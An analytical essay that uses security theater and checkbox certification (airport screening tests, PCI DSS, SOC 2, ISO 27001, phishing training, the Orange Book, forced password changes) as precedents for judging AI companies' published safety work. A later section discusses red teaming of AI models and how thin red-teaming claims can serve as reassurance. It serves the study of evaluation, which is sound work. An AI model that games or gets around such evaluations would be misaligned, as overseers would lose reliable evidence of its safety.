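# Security theater and checkbox certification as precedents for AI safety

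## What security theater and certification are

Security theater is any measure that makes people feel safer while adding little or no security. The cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier coined the term in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear*. Popik notes in *Security Theater*, a collection of early uses of the phrase, that it became popular as a description of the airport checks that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. Checkbox certification is a related problem in business. A company earns a certificate by showing that it has the items on a list, and nobody tests thoroughly whether they work.

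Security theater and checkbox certification have been problems for decades in information security, the protection of computers and the data on them. AI companies now publish a good deal of safety work, including test results, policies, certificates and reports by outside evaluators. Outsiders can see this work much more easily than they can judge it. Buyers of computer security have long been in the same position, so their experience is worth studying.

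### Feeling safe and being safe

Schneier argued in *The Psychology of Security* (2007) that the word "security" refers to two different things. One is the probabilities of various harms and how much a given countermeasure lowers them. The other is a feeling, which can change independently of those probabilities.

That gives four combinations. Somebody in a peaceful town who goes out without a bulletproof vest feels safe and is safe. In the hours after the September 11 attacks people felt unsafe with good reason, since nobody yet knew how large the plot was, and Schneier thinks that grounding every aircraft was a sensible response. The nervous flyer feels unsafe but is safe: when Schneier wrote, air crashes killed only hundreds of people a year worldwide. The same person may drive to the airport quite calmly, feeling safe and being a good deal less so, though cars were killing about 40,000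 people a year in the United States alone. (These are raw totals and not rates per mile, but they serve for the illustration.)

Security theater makes people feel safer but leaves their actual risk about the same. *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) gives the example of guards in office lobbies who check that each visitor has a photo ID, though no one has explained what having one proves. Another example is the National Guard troops who stood in US airports after September 11 with unloaded guns.

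The public sometimes sees through security theater. Schneier, in *The Feeling and Reality of Security*, argues that people's sense of security comes to match their actual security when they have enough good and bad outcomes to learn from and emotion doesn't interfere too much. People can discover that a burglar alarm is useless because burglaries are common and anyone can look up the crime rate. A national antiterrorism system is harder to judge, because if there were no attacks before it and none after it, the public can learn almost nothing from the record about whether it works. A business choosing a supplier to hold its data often faces a similar problem, since a year without a known breach is weak evidence that the supplier's protections are any good.

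Schneier had regularly attacked security theater as a waste, but he partly retracted that view in *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007). He had visited friends in a maternity ward where every baby wore a radio ankle tag that set off an alarm if it passed the doors. The United States had seen about 233 infant abductions in 22 years, against some 4 million births a year, so the chance for any one baby was about 1 in 375,000. Infant mortality from all causes was 1 in 145. The tags could do very little to reduce such a small risk, but they were cheap, and they calmed mothers when doctors took their babies away for tests.

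So when people fear a risk more than they should, a measure that only reassures them can bring their fear closer to the actual risk. Schneier gives tamper-resistant drug packaging as another example. Manufacturers introduced it in the 1980s after highly publicised poisonings. A poisoner can get through the seal with a syringe, but random poisoning was always very rare, and the packaging reduced the public's exaggerated fear of it. Schneier adds that ankle tags also protect hospitals in court, whether or not they make babies safer. A hospital without them could lose a lawsuit to a weeping parent even if the statistics supported its decision. Organisations can therefore have sound reasons to buy a visible measure regardless of whether it works.

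The concession is narrow, because Schneier still holds that theater is usually a bad trade, that too much of it makes people feel safer than they are, and that politicians and companies mostly use it to avoid the hard work. In *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, the technology columnist Peter Glaskowsky (2008) welcomed the change of view but still called theater "a kind of fraud". He also reported an objection from the audience at one of Schneier's talks that if the threat later grows, people will still feel safe and underestimate the danger.

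The argument also depends on somebody knowing the real risk. Hospitals could count abductions, but nobody can reliably estimate many of the risks from new AI systems, so nobody can tell whether a reassuring measure is correcting an exaggerated fear or creating a false sense of security.

### Secure, compliant, certified

In sales material, claims that a company is secure, complies with a standard, or holds a certificate sound much alike. Security concerns what would happen if a capable attacker tried to get in. Compliance means meeting the written requirements of a standard, contract or law. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines a certificate as an independent body's "written assurance" that a product, service or system meets specific requirements.

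A company can be secure, compliant or certified without being the other two. A three-person firm that stores almost no data and updates its machines promptly may be hard to breach, but without written policies it would fail a standard that requires them. A company can meet every requirement and still be breached by a kind of attack that the standard's drafters never considered. It can comply in full but have no certificate because it never paid for an audit. It can also hold a valid certificate after dropping the routines that the auditor saw. These distinctions matter in practice because attackers have breached certified companies.

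The bodies that write security standards are fairly open about the standards' limits. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), the rulebook for businesses that handle payment cards, describes its contents as a baseline and a minimum. A control is a specific safeguard or procedure that an organisation says it operates, and ISO (2024) notes in its rules for firms that audit information security that "Controls may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect." The protection tends to be overstated later, when a reader takes a certificate as proof of security.

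### One claim, from the standard to the reader

Six links connect a security goal to a customer's trust: a standard, controls, evidence, an assessor, a report and a reader. One rule about user accounts in PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, illustrates all six.

The goal is to keep card numbers from people with no business reason to see them. But an employee may keep old access after moving to another department, or a contractor's login may stay open after the contractor leaves. Requirement 7.2.4 of the standard, mandatory since the end of March 2025, therefore obliges a company to review all user accounts, including those of outside vendors, at least once every six months. The company must correct any access that is no longer appropriate, and management must acknowledge that the remaining access is still appropriate.

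The control is what the company actually does about this. For example, a chain of shops might send each manager a list of accounts twice a year, and the manager crosses out the names that no longer belong. The evidence it leaves is a written procedure, the dated lists that managers returned, and records of the accounts that the IT department closed.

An outside firm or person, the assessor, then examines the company against the standard. The PCI Security Standards Council gives assessors three methods: examining documents, settings and logs, observing people or systems at work, and interviewing staff. To test the account review, the assessor has to examine the policy and the documented results of past reviews, and interview the people responsible. A manager who approves two hundred names in a minute without reading them leaves much the same record as one who thinks about each name. Neighbouring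 requirements have the assessor compare users' privileges on the live system with the approvals on file. This will reveal some careless work, but privileges that a manager approved carelessly will still match the file.

The assessor writes up the results in a Report on Compliance, which companies may treat as sensitive. Customers get a much shorter document, the Attestation of Compliance, and some readers see only a list of companies. Mastercard's *SDP Compliant Registered Service Provider List* (2025) names service providers that have registered with Mastercard and for which Mastercard has received an attestation by an approved assessor. The Council warns customers against relying on such a list alone when a supplier meets card-security requirements on their behalf, because a name on the list does not show that the assessment covered those requirements.

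By the end of the chain, a question about several hundred individual logins has become a yes or no about a whole company. The detail most easily lost along the way is scope, meaning the systems, risks and period that an assessment covers. ATPCO's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Attestation of Compliance for Report on Compliance* (2025), from a company that distributes airline fares, names IBM as the assessor and gives the scope as ATPCO's mainframe environment. That scope is not improper, and the document states it openly, but a customer who had heard only that ATPCO "is PCI compliant" would not know that the assessment was limited to the mainframe environment.

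### How three common assessments work

**PCI DSS** applies to businesses that store, process or transmit card data, or that could affect its security. The Council writes the standard, while the card brands and the merchants' banks decide who has to prove compliance. Under Mastercard's *Site data protection merchant levels*, a merchant with more than six million transactions a year needs an annual assessment that ends in a Report on Compliance, and a merchant with between one and six million fills in an annual self-assessment questionnaire. In an outside assessment, a Qualified Security Assessor confirms the scope and tests the company against twelve groups of requirements. The assessor may check a sample of servers or staff, chosen without the company's influence, but must test every applicable requirement. Planned controls do not count. A company that has a legitimate, documented reason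 for not meeting a requirement as written may substitute another safeguard, which the assessor must validate every year. The first time a recurring task applies to a company, the company only needs to have done it in the latest interval and to have documented procedures for continuing. A pass means that the assessor found the applicable requirements in place within the scope.

**SOC 2** is an examination designed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) for companies that provide services to other organisations, such as cloud hosts. A licensed accounting firm carries it out. The result is an attestation, meaning the accountants' professional opinion, which Secure Controls Framework's *SOC 2* distinguishes from a certification. According to AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), management first describes its system and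 asserts in writing that the controls meet the institute's criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The accountants then test the controls and give an opinion on those assertions. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, typically six to twelve months according to *SOC 2 Report*, a guide by the compliance vendor CertPro. A favourable Type II opinion means that the controls gave "reasonable assurance" that the company met its service commitments and system requirements. The company sets those commitments itself, and it may leave a subcontractor's controls out of the description. AICPA also restricts the report to readers who know the system and its risks, so most people who see a SOC 2 badge on a public web page are not the report's intended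 readers.

**ISO 27001** instead covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines it uses to identify its security risks, decide what to do about them and check its own work. ISO publishes the standard jointly with the IEC but certifies nobody. Separate certification bodies do the auditing, and accreditation bodies vouch for the certifiers, though accreditation is not compulsory. IAS (2021), an American accreditation body, describes a three-year cycle with an initial audit in two stages, a surveillance audit in each of the next two years and a recertification audit in the third. An organisation may not exclude any of the standard's core clauses, as IEC (2022) states, but it assesses and treats risks according to its own needs, and its management system may cover only one section of the organisation. ISO says conformity means that the organisation has put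 in place a system to manage the risks to its data. Two certified companies can therefore have quite different safeguards, and a customer cannot tell from the certificates alone which company's are stronger.

### The visible safety work of AI companies

AI companies produce several kinds of safety work that outsiders can see. A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Safety policies set out in advance which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail as an adversary would, and companies publish some of the results. In outside evaluations, an independent group or a government institute tests a model or reviews the company's case that it is safe.

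The last kind is certificates, some of which cover the same standards that any software company uses. There is also a newer standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, which is built around a management system, like ISO 27001. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that India's accreditation board uses to assess certifiers, reproduces the rules for auditing against ISO/IEC 42001. Certifiers may not sell consulting on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management to the clients they certify. Every auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, and the team must be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the relevant part of the client's management system. These demands are substantial, but the audit still examines how a company manages its AI work, and a well-run company can release a model that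 behaves badly.

The six links carry over to this work reasonably well.

| Link | Account review under PCI DSS | Nearest counterpart at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Review all accounts every six months | The company's own safety policy, or ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Controls | Managers check lists of accounts | Safeguards such as filters on dangerous requests |
| Evidence | Returned lists, records of closed accounts | Test results and red-teaming findings |
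| Assessor | Qualified Security Assessor | Outside evaluator or certification body; for many tests, the company itself |
| Report | Report on Compliance and attestation | System card, evaluator's report or certificate |
| Reader | Customers, banks, card brands | Customers, regulators, the public |

The comparison is loosest at the top of the table, where an AI company often writes the standard it then reports on. Suppose a company announces that it tested whether a new model could help people build weapons and found the risk to be low. The staff who ran the tests may have reported them accurately, and the announcement may match their report word for word. The model could still be dangerous because the policy named the wrong ability, the tests were too easy, or the company changed the model afterwards. Customers in information security have had to ask which links in the chain behind every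 certificate could contain a false claim that looks true, and the same question applies to each kind of visible safety work.

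## Protections that people can see but that stop little

A company can truthfully describe its safeguards, such as a guard in the lobby or a training course for staff, and an assessor can confirm the whole description, but customers can still be in danger because the safeguards stop little.

### Why weak measures last

Weak security measures often follow a scare. In 2001 a passenger tried to set off explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight to the United States. Several years later, passengers at US airports had to start taking off their shoes for screening, as CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy* recounts. After a scare like that, officials will be blamed if they do nothing and it happens again. They get credit for a new rule straight away because every traveller can see it, even though nobody yet knows whether it would catch the next bomber.

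Effective security measures that the public doesn't see get less credit. Schneier told Newsweek that the most important changes to air security since September 11 were stronger cockpit doors and passengers who know they must fight back (Rahmanan, 2026, *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*). Neither is part of the checkpoint, where the public sees security at work.

Attacks are so rare that a record without any doesn't show whether a checkpoint works, so experience rarely corrects the mistake. Officials who learn of a failure have good reason to keep it secret, because a list of gaps would help attackers, but secrecy also spares the officials embarrassment. Whoever abolishes a useless rule will take the blame for anything that goes wrong afterwards.

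### What would show that a measure is theater

Neither the annoyance a measure causes nor its record of activity shows whether it is theater. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening in the United States, answers its critics by pointing to the thousands of prohibited items its officers find each year, including a knife inside a toothpaste tube and a smoke grenade in a jar of peanut butter. These finds show that officers can find hidden items, but the count doesn't give a success rate because nobody knows how many prohibited items got through.

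Deciding whether a measure is theater requires testing it against the threat it exists to stop. Testers send a realistic imitation of the threat at the measure, count how often it gets through, and compare that with what would have happened without the measure. If the measure makes little difference and people still trust it for protection, it is theater. The test should come without warning, and it should cover the whole arrangement, because a good scanner is useless if the officer ignores the alarm.

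Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation at Metropolitan State University of Denver, told Rahmanan that airport screening is not theater, and asked how anyone could count the attacks it had deterred. He points to January 1973, when the US government introduced universal screening of passengers and bags. Hijackings of US airlines fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973. Rahmanan notes that screening may not account for the whole drop, but a checkpoint that catches very little can still deter attackers for as long as they overestimate it.

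### Airport checkpoints

In 2015, undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, posed as passengers and tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons through checkpoints. They succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, according to officials cited in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015). One tester set off the metal detector, but the officers who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back. The department classified the results, but officials confirmed the figure to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*.

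That November, the department's inspector general told a House committee that his auditors had run multiple tests at eight airports of different sizes, including some with private screeners, and that the results were consistent across all eight (Roth 2015, *TSA*). Early press reports had put the number of airports in the dozens. The auditors tested the checkpoint as a whole, under real conditions, and found failures of equipment, procedure and people.

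In 2013 the head of the TSA played down earlier failures by calling the testers "super terrorists" who knew which weaknesses to exploit. That excuse did not apply in 2015, because Roth's auditors had no special knowledge or training. Screeners caught three of their 70 attempts, a detection rate of about 4 percent. The sample is small, but if the attempts were typical, a true rate above about 12 percent would be unlikely to produce so few catches.

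Later checkpoint tests went somewhat better. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cites a source familiar with the next classified report, who said that checkpoints had failed more than half the time and that 80 percent was "in the ballpark". The inspector general's public summary (DHS OIG, 2017) gave no failure rate but reported weaknesses in the screeners, equipment and procedures. Roth told Congress that checked baggage screening had not improved between 2009 and 2014 despite an investment of more than $550 million, and *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (DHS OIG, 2022) reported further weaknesses.

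TSA staff also ran covert tests at their own airports. When an outside contractor repeated those tests in 2015, the screeners did worse. The agency concluded that its local results had probably overstated screeners' performance, partly because airports had trouble keeping the tests secret, according to GAO's *TSA Covert Testing*, a 2019 report by congressional auditors. In an earlier breach of secrecy, a message sent over a TSA network described a pair of testers and their methods, and an official tried to recall it within 14 minutes, Defense Daily reported in 2009.

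Some of the tests also targeted the wrong threats. The TSA's 2016 risk assessment listed 20 possible attacks through the faster lanes for pre-approved travellers, but the office overseeing the local tests included those lanes in only one of the 30 scenarios it planned for 2017. Even good tests led to few repairs. Another TSA office had referred nine weaknesses for repair since 2015, and by September 2018 the agency had formally resolved none of them, according to GAO's *Aviation Security*. The TSA accepted all of GAO's recommendations, and in 2020 it introduced a new testing programme to get more reliable detection rates.

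The latest dispute is again about shoes. In July 2025 the department let passengers keep them on, promising shorter waits and citing better technology. The inspector general's covert testing reportedly found that the scanners could not screen shoes effectively. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 that the department had restricted a key finding to 13 people, excluding the leaders of the TSA, which would have to fix the problem. The department and the TSA call the report misleading, say they have taken all the recommended steps, and cite more than 1,000 red-team tests of their own, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. Without the results, the number of tests is not evidence that the scanners can screen shoes effectively.

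The finding is awkward for the TSA's critics as well. Schneier still counts taking off shoes among the rules that make nobody safer, yet dropping the rule seems to have opened a gap. (Whether officers would have spotted a bomb in a shoe on the X-ray belt is another matter.)

The airport checkpoints of 2015 were close to theater as a way of detecting bombs. Abolishing screening could still do harm, because the checkpoints may have deterred some attackers, an effect the auditors couldn't measure without an unscreened airport for comparison. Roth told Congress there was "no easy substitute for the checkpoint", and he wanted the TSA to repair it.

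### Phishing training

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. This practice is easier to test than an airport checkpoint, because an employer can withhold the lessons from randomly chosen staff.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports on a trial of this kind at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. In 2023, the organisation sent 19,789 employees one fake email a month for eight months, drawn from a set of ten. It divided them at random into five groups of about 3,950. People in the control group who clicked on a fake link saw only an error page, while those who clicked in the other four groups got a lesson. The lesson was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and either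 general or about the email that had fooled them.

On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The improvement was statistically significant, but the choice of email affected click rates far more, as these five examples show.

| Subject of the fake email | Control group who clicked | Range across the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
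| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

An employer without a control group could send the vacation email in January and the password email in June, and then mistakenly report that training had cut clicks by more than 90 percent. Ho and colleagues point out that some earlier workplace studies reported falling click rates without a true control group, so phishing emails that were easier to spot might explain the fall.

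The lessons had so little effect partly because staff ignored them. Staff closed the page at once in 37 to 51 percent of cases, depending on the type of lesson, and completed only 24 percent of the lessons. Also, only staff who clicked received a lesson. About one in ten clicked in a typical round, although 56 percent did so at least once over the eight months.

The result for interactive lessons was more hopeful. People who finished one had 19 percent lower odds of clicking later than people who received one without finishing it. The finishers may have been more careful to begin with, but people who finished reading-only lessons did no better than those who didn't, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

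UC San Diego Health also required a general security course every year. Staff who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as staff who had last taken it more than a year before. This is weaker evidence than the trial, because the organisation did not assign the dates at random and everyone compared had taken the course at some point. A benefit that never wore off would therefore not show up, but earlier researchers found that what people learn from such courses fades within months.

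Phishing training, in the form that most employers use, has a real but very small effect. (The researchers counted only clicks, so it might have other benefits, such as prompting staff to report suspicious emails sooner.) It becomes theater when an employer relies on it to keep attackers out. Employers still have reasons to keep it, because the US health department recommends it for medium and large healthcare organisations and it helps employers to satisfy regulations and insurers' guidelines. It also leaves a record that would look respectable in an audit. In an average month of the trial, 83.7 percent of staff were up to date with the annual course, but whether they were up to date had no detectable connection with whether they clicked.

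### Red teaming of AI models

The people who carried fake bombs through airports were a red team, and AI companies have their models attacked for much the same reason. But the airport red team's results were evidence about someone else's safeguard, whereas AI companies often announce that they have red-teamed a model without publishing the results. The public then knows only that a test took place, and has to take reassurance from that.

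*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six red-teaming exercises on models of that period, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and surveyed 104 research papers to see what the term covered in practice. Those models are long out of date, but the differences between the exercises would matter for any model. A few teams looked for one specific danger, such as a risk to national security, while most had a broad brief to find harmful behaviour. Some companies invited experts, and two of the six exercises lasted six or seven months before release. Others used paid members of the public or visitors to a hacking conference, who spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. People who were short of time tended to repeat easy kinds of attack, so risks that took more effort to probe may have gone untested.

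The reports varied just as much. Only three of the six exercises led to any published examples of the harmful behaviour, and only one led to the release of a full set of 38,961 attacks. None came with a complete account of the costs. Companies often gave few details of how they had dealt with the problems, so outsiders could not tell whether the problems had been solved.

Feffer and colleagues objected mainly to how people were using the idea of red teaming. A US executive order on AI mentioned red teaming eight times but did not specify which flaws a team should look for, who should be on it or what should happen to its findings. Red teaming could become a mere stamp of approval, and the researchers wrote that gestures towards it as a cure for every risk "verge on security theater" because they do more to calm regulators than to solve a defined problem.

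They also observed that none of the six exercises had led a company to withhold a model. The finding is limited because they searched public reports, where a model that a red team had stopped might never have appeared. They did not dismiss the practice. In every case the red team found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

A year later, Microsoft's red team described what it had learned from more than 80 operations in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). The team starts from the harm a particular product could do and works back to how it might happen. The same model poses far more risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps somebody write fiction, so no fixed list of questions will do for both. The team distinguishes red teaming from benchmarking, which puts the same questions to many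 models to compare their scores. A red team can look for kinds of harm that no benchmark covers yet, but this takes much more human effort.

If they are right, some of the variety that troubled Feffer and colleagues is inherent in red teaming. Bullwinkel and colleagues also reject the idea that a round of red teaming can certify a system as safe. They recommend repeated cycles in which testers break a system and developers fix it, as Microsoft did with its Phi-3 models, so that attacks require steadily more resources.

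One of the five case studies in Microsoft's red-teaming paper is a video-processing service that relied on an outdated software component. The red team found the flaw, and the service's developers updated the component and cut it off from the network. This was a real security improvement, but it is the only repair described in the case studies. The paper doesn't give the total number of flaws that Microsoft's teams found or the share that its developers fixed, so outsiders have to take the company's word for how well the whole program works.

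### Weak measures and oversold ones

Phishing training is a weak measure because it does little to stop people from falling for phishing. Red teaming is good at finding flaws, and a successful attack proves that one exists, but companies can oversell it by presenting it as proof that no flaws remain. When the attacks fail, that shows only that this team didn't find a weakness with the time and kind of access it had.

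A company with a weak safety measure should improve it or stop relying on it. If the measure is useful but oversold, the company can keep it and correct the claim, mostly by reporting more. Feffer and colleagues ask companies to report at least the resources a red-teaming exercise used, whether it met goals set in advance, what the developers did about the findings, and what other evaluations the model went through. They also want companies to name any important risks the team knowingly did not address.

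If a company says only "We red-teamed the model extensively," readers can't dispute the claim because it gives no details. They could dispute a report that eight biologists spent three months trying to get dangerous help from the model, succeeded in two ways, and failed when they tried both again after the developers' repairs. If the company also disclosed that nobody tested the model in languages other than English, readers would know that the results don't show how it behaves in Arabic.

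Microsoft's team agrees that organisations need clearer ways to communicate their methods and findings. In 2025 it left open how far to standardise them, and cautioned that individual frameworks are often too restrictive. When companies don't report the effort behind a result, two announcements that a red team "found no serious problems" look the same, even if one company gave experts half a year and the other gave conference visitors 50 minutes each.

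## How a safety goal becomes a list of requirements

Two red teams can report the same result after very different amounts of work, so buyers and regulators have good reason to want a standard that lists what every company must do. The list is hard to write because an assessor needs specific items to check, and a company may satisfy every item and still miss the goal, such as keeping customers' data safe or preventing a model from helping anyone build a weapon.

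### Why assessors can't check for "secure"

The US National Academies noted in *Computers at Risk* (1991) that anyone who calls a computer system secure is measuring it against some criteria, stated or not. A small firm's network may keep out a bored teenager but not a foreign intelligence service. Two competent assessors asked only whether the network is "secure" could reach opposite verdicts, and the firm couldn't predict which it would get.

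Drafters of standards therefore replace the word with questions that any two assessors should answer alike, such as whether the company reviews its user accounts every six months and whether it keeps logs. Companies then know what to prepare, and assessors can fail them without a long argument about judgement. Lawmakers can also attach consequences to the answers. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) describes a 2018 Ohio law that shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they have appropriate controls in place, such as those in a framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

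The resulting list leaves out whatever an assessor can't easily check. A standard can require a manager to sign an account list, for example, but not to read it carefully. The list also misses weaknesses that fall between its items. A company may protect each of two systems exactly as the standard requires and overlook the connection between them, which is where a good attacker would look. The list can also become outdated, because attackers keep learning between revisions.

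### Government evaluation since the 1960s

Until the 1960s, computer security mostly meant locking the computer room. Then time-sharing let many people use one machine at once, and military and intelligence agencies had to keep ordinary users away from classified data. Many experts thought the answer was to set security standards and test systems against them. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a paper for Microsoft, Stewart Baker calls this approach "at best a partial success", though still the closest thing anyone has to an answer.

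The first official study, by a Pentagon task force that met from 1967 to 1969, concluded that nobody could yet build a system that would protect classified data while people without clearance used it. Lipner (2015) describes what followed in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, drawing partly on his own work on the problem in the 1970s. The Defense Department first paid for research on purpose-built secure systems. In the late 1970s, it decided instead to publish criteria and evaluate the products that manufacturers were already selling.

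The criteria came out in August 1983, in a document known as the Orange Book. A product could earn a class from D, for minimal protection, up to A1, for a verified design. Class C2, near the bottom, covered features such as controls over which users could open a file. From B1 upwards, the computer itself had to label information by secrecy level and keep it from people without the right clearance.

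Some items were easy to check. A draft had given IBM's security product RACF as an example of a C2 candidate, but in 1984 RACF earned only C1. People at the time attributed this to one missing control, which would have ensured that a new file contained no data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought the control would slow the machine too much. A competing product had the control and earned C2.

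Other items were open to interpretation. The book came from people who had worked on computer security for years and shared an understanding of phrases like "named objects", the things to which a C2 system had to control access. The evaluators were different people, and they argued with manufacturers about whether "named objects" included, for instance, the channels between running programs. One contributor to the evaluators' online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". The list was supposed to make judgement unnecessary, but the evaluators were still exercising it. They also insisted on detailed design documents even for the lower classes. Manufacturers added staff or hired contractors to write them, and the documents served to satisfy evaluators rather than guide developers.

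The drafters expected customers to want secrecy labels and manufacturers to move from C2 to the higher classes, but few did. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had completed an evaluation at B2 or above. A Navy experiment had found that a message system with strict labelling was almost unusable. Schneier, in *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World* (2001), adds that testing was expensive, that only a few labs controlled it, and that the ratings were poorly suited to civilian buyers. The government adopted a more modest goal, "C2 by '92", and required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Completed evaluations rose from four in 1990 to 17 in 1994.

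The Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book at the end of the 1990s. Certification under it was slow. Kash complained in *Faulty criteria* (2007) that federal buyers increasingly had to choose between a certified product that was nearly obsolete and a current one that hadn't been tested.

In the late 1990s, more people began to look for flaws in commercial software and demonstrate them in public, and it became clear that evaluated products withstood attacks no better than others. In 2014, the US arm of the scheme said that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. It kept only narrow tests of particular features.

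Lipner thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good because it led researchers and manufacturers to pursue unproductive approaches. But he acknowledges that most major manufacturers sought a C2 rating for their operating systems, and that the features C2 required are common today. Nobody knows whether manufacturers would have added them anyway.

### Forced password changes

For decades, organisations made people change their passwords every month or few months. When organisations first adopted the rule, cracking a password could take months of computing, so a user who changed it often enough could replace it before anyone cracked it. A change might also lock out an intruder who had secretly learned the old password. And the rule suits a checklist well, since an assessor only has to look at one setting.

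*The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) reports the first large-scale test of whether the rule locks intruders out. The University of North Carolina, which required a new password every three months, gave the researchers 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts, in the order each user had chosen them. The researchers cracked about 60 percent of the passwords by scrambling guesses and looking for matches. For 7,752 accounts, they cracked at least one password that the user had later replaced.

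The researchers then simulated an intruder who knows an old password and wants the new one. Many people only edit the old one, so "tar!heel1" becomes "tar!heel2" and "dance#7" becomes "dance#78". The researchers used some of the accounts to work out which edits were likely to succeed soonest, and their program tried the edits in that order on the other accounts.

An intruder with a stolen file of scrambled passwords can make as many guesses as he likes. The program then found the later password for 41 percent of accounts, taking less than three seconds per success on average. With a shorter list of edits, it succeeded for 17 percent of accounts after fewer than five guesses on average, few enough to try on a live login page. Among users who had made such edits before, it found a later password for 63 percent.

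The sample probably overstates the attack's success somewhat, because it leaves out accounts whose passwords the researchers never cracked. Even if the method had failed on all of those, it would still have worked on about 31 percent of all the accounts. However, the forced change did defeat this attack in most accounts. The study also had no comparison group of people who never had to change their passwords, so Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the rule leads people to pick weaker passwords.

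The FTC's *Time to rethink mandatory password changes* (2016), by the chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, cites further evidence against the rule. A mathematical analysis from Carleton University showed that frequent changes only slightly slow down an attacker who is guessing systematically. An intruder who has already been inside an account may also have installed software that records the next password. At Carnegie Mellon University, people who said the password policy annoyed them chose weaker passwords than people who didn't. The technologist acknowledged that nobody had yet run a controlled study of how the rule affects behaviour, but still advised organisations to reconsider it.

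NIST advised against routine password changes in 2017, seven years after the North Carolina study, and turned the advice into a prohibition eight years later. Under its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), a service "SHALL NOT" require users to change passwords periodically, but must force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. The guidelines also forbid rules like those for the North Carolina accounts, which required a mixture of letters, digits and symbols.

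The card industry's standard has only partly dropped mandatory password changes. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's FAQ, where a password is the only thing protecting an account, companies must either have users change it at least every 90 days or continuously analyse the security of accounts and adjust access in real time. The rule doesn't apply where users also need a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. A company can therefore satisfy both the Council and NIST, but one of the Council's accepted options, probably the easier one to set up, is the practice that NIST now prohibits. An assessor can clearly verify the 90-day setting whether or not the rule improves security.

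### What can go wrong when a company follows every rule

A US tax agency standard also required passwords to expire. This was one of 148 problems that Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) reported in *Compliance Cautions*, after searching three American standards for rules that could leave an organisation poorly protected even if staff followed them exactly as written. The standards were the Internal Revenue Service's rules for protecting tax information, PCI DSS, and part of the standard for the electric grid. Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience in security, did the reading line by line, and at least three of them read each standard. All six read the tax rules, where they discarded any problem on which they did not all agree.

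The tax rules had the most problems, with 81 across 309 controls. The researchers rated 15 of the 81 as high or extremely high risks.

| Kind of problem | Number in the tax rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Following the rule could expose data | 37 | After a break-in, staff may restore a backup without checking whether the attacker had already infected it |
| The process lacks necessary detail | 27 | Staff check that every third storage device was properly destroyed, however much data each one held |
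| The wording is ambiguous | 14 | Someone must review the access policy after a "significant change", but the rules don't define one or name the reviewer |
| Nobody can enforce the rule | 3 | Requirements for guards and badges extend to people who work at home |

Many of these flaws could be fixed with a sentence. Others come from trying to write one rule for every organisation. A bank and a village tax office can't sensibly share a definition of "significant change", so the drafters left the term vague. A company that wants to avoid the review can therefore decide that no significant change has happened.

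Four experts who worked with the standards then examined 49 of the problems. They confirmed 36, called ten plausible and rejected three. Two of the experts worked for New York City's cyber defence agency and could look for the problems on their own network. These two rejected one problem because the city encrypts entire tax records, including some names that the rules don't require it to protect. Another organisation might not do this. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) looks further into such measures, which organisations add because they see gaps in the standards they have to follow.

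The high confirmation rate isn't an estimate for all 148 problems, because the researchers deliberately gave the experts more of the serious ones. Experts could confirm a problem if they had seen it, or signs of it, in a real organisation, even if it hadn't led to a breach. The New York experts thought the problems were less likely to cause trouble than the researchers did, but agreed with them about how severe the trouble would be.

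All four experts had seen auditors use standards like these as checklists, although NIST insists that nobody should. In early 2018, three auditors went through the tax rules line by line with New York's officials. Such audits count against another objection, that the researchers read the standards too literally.

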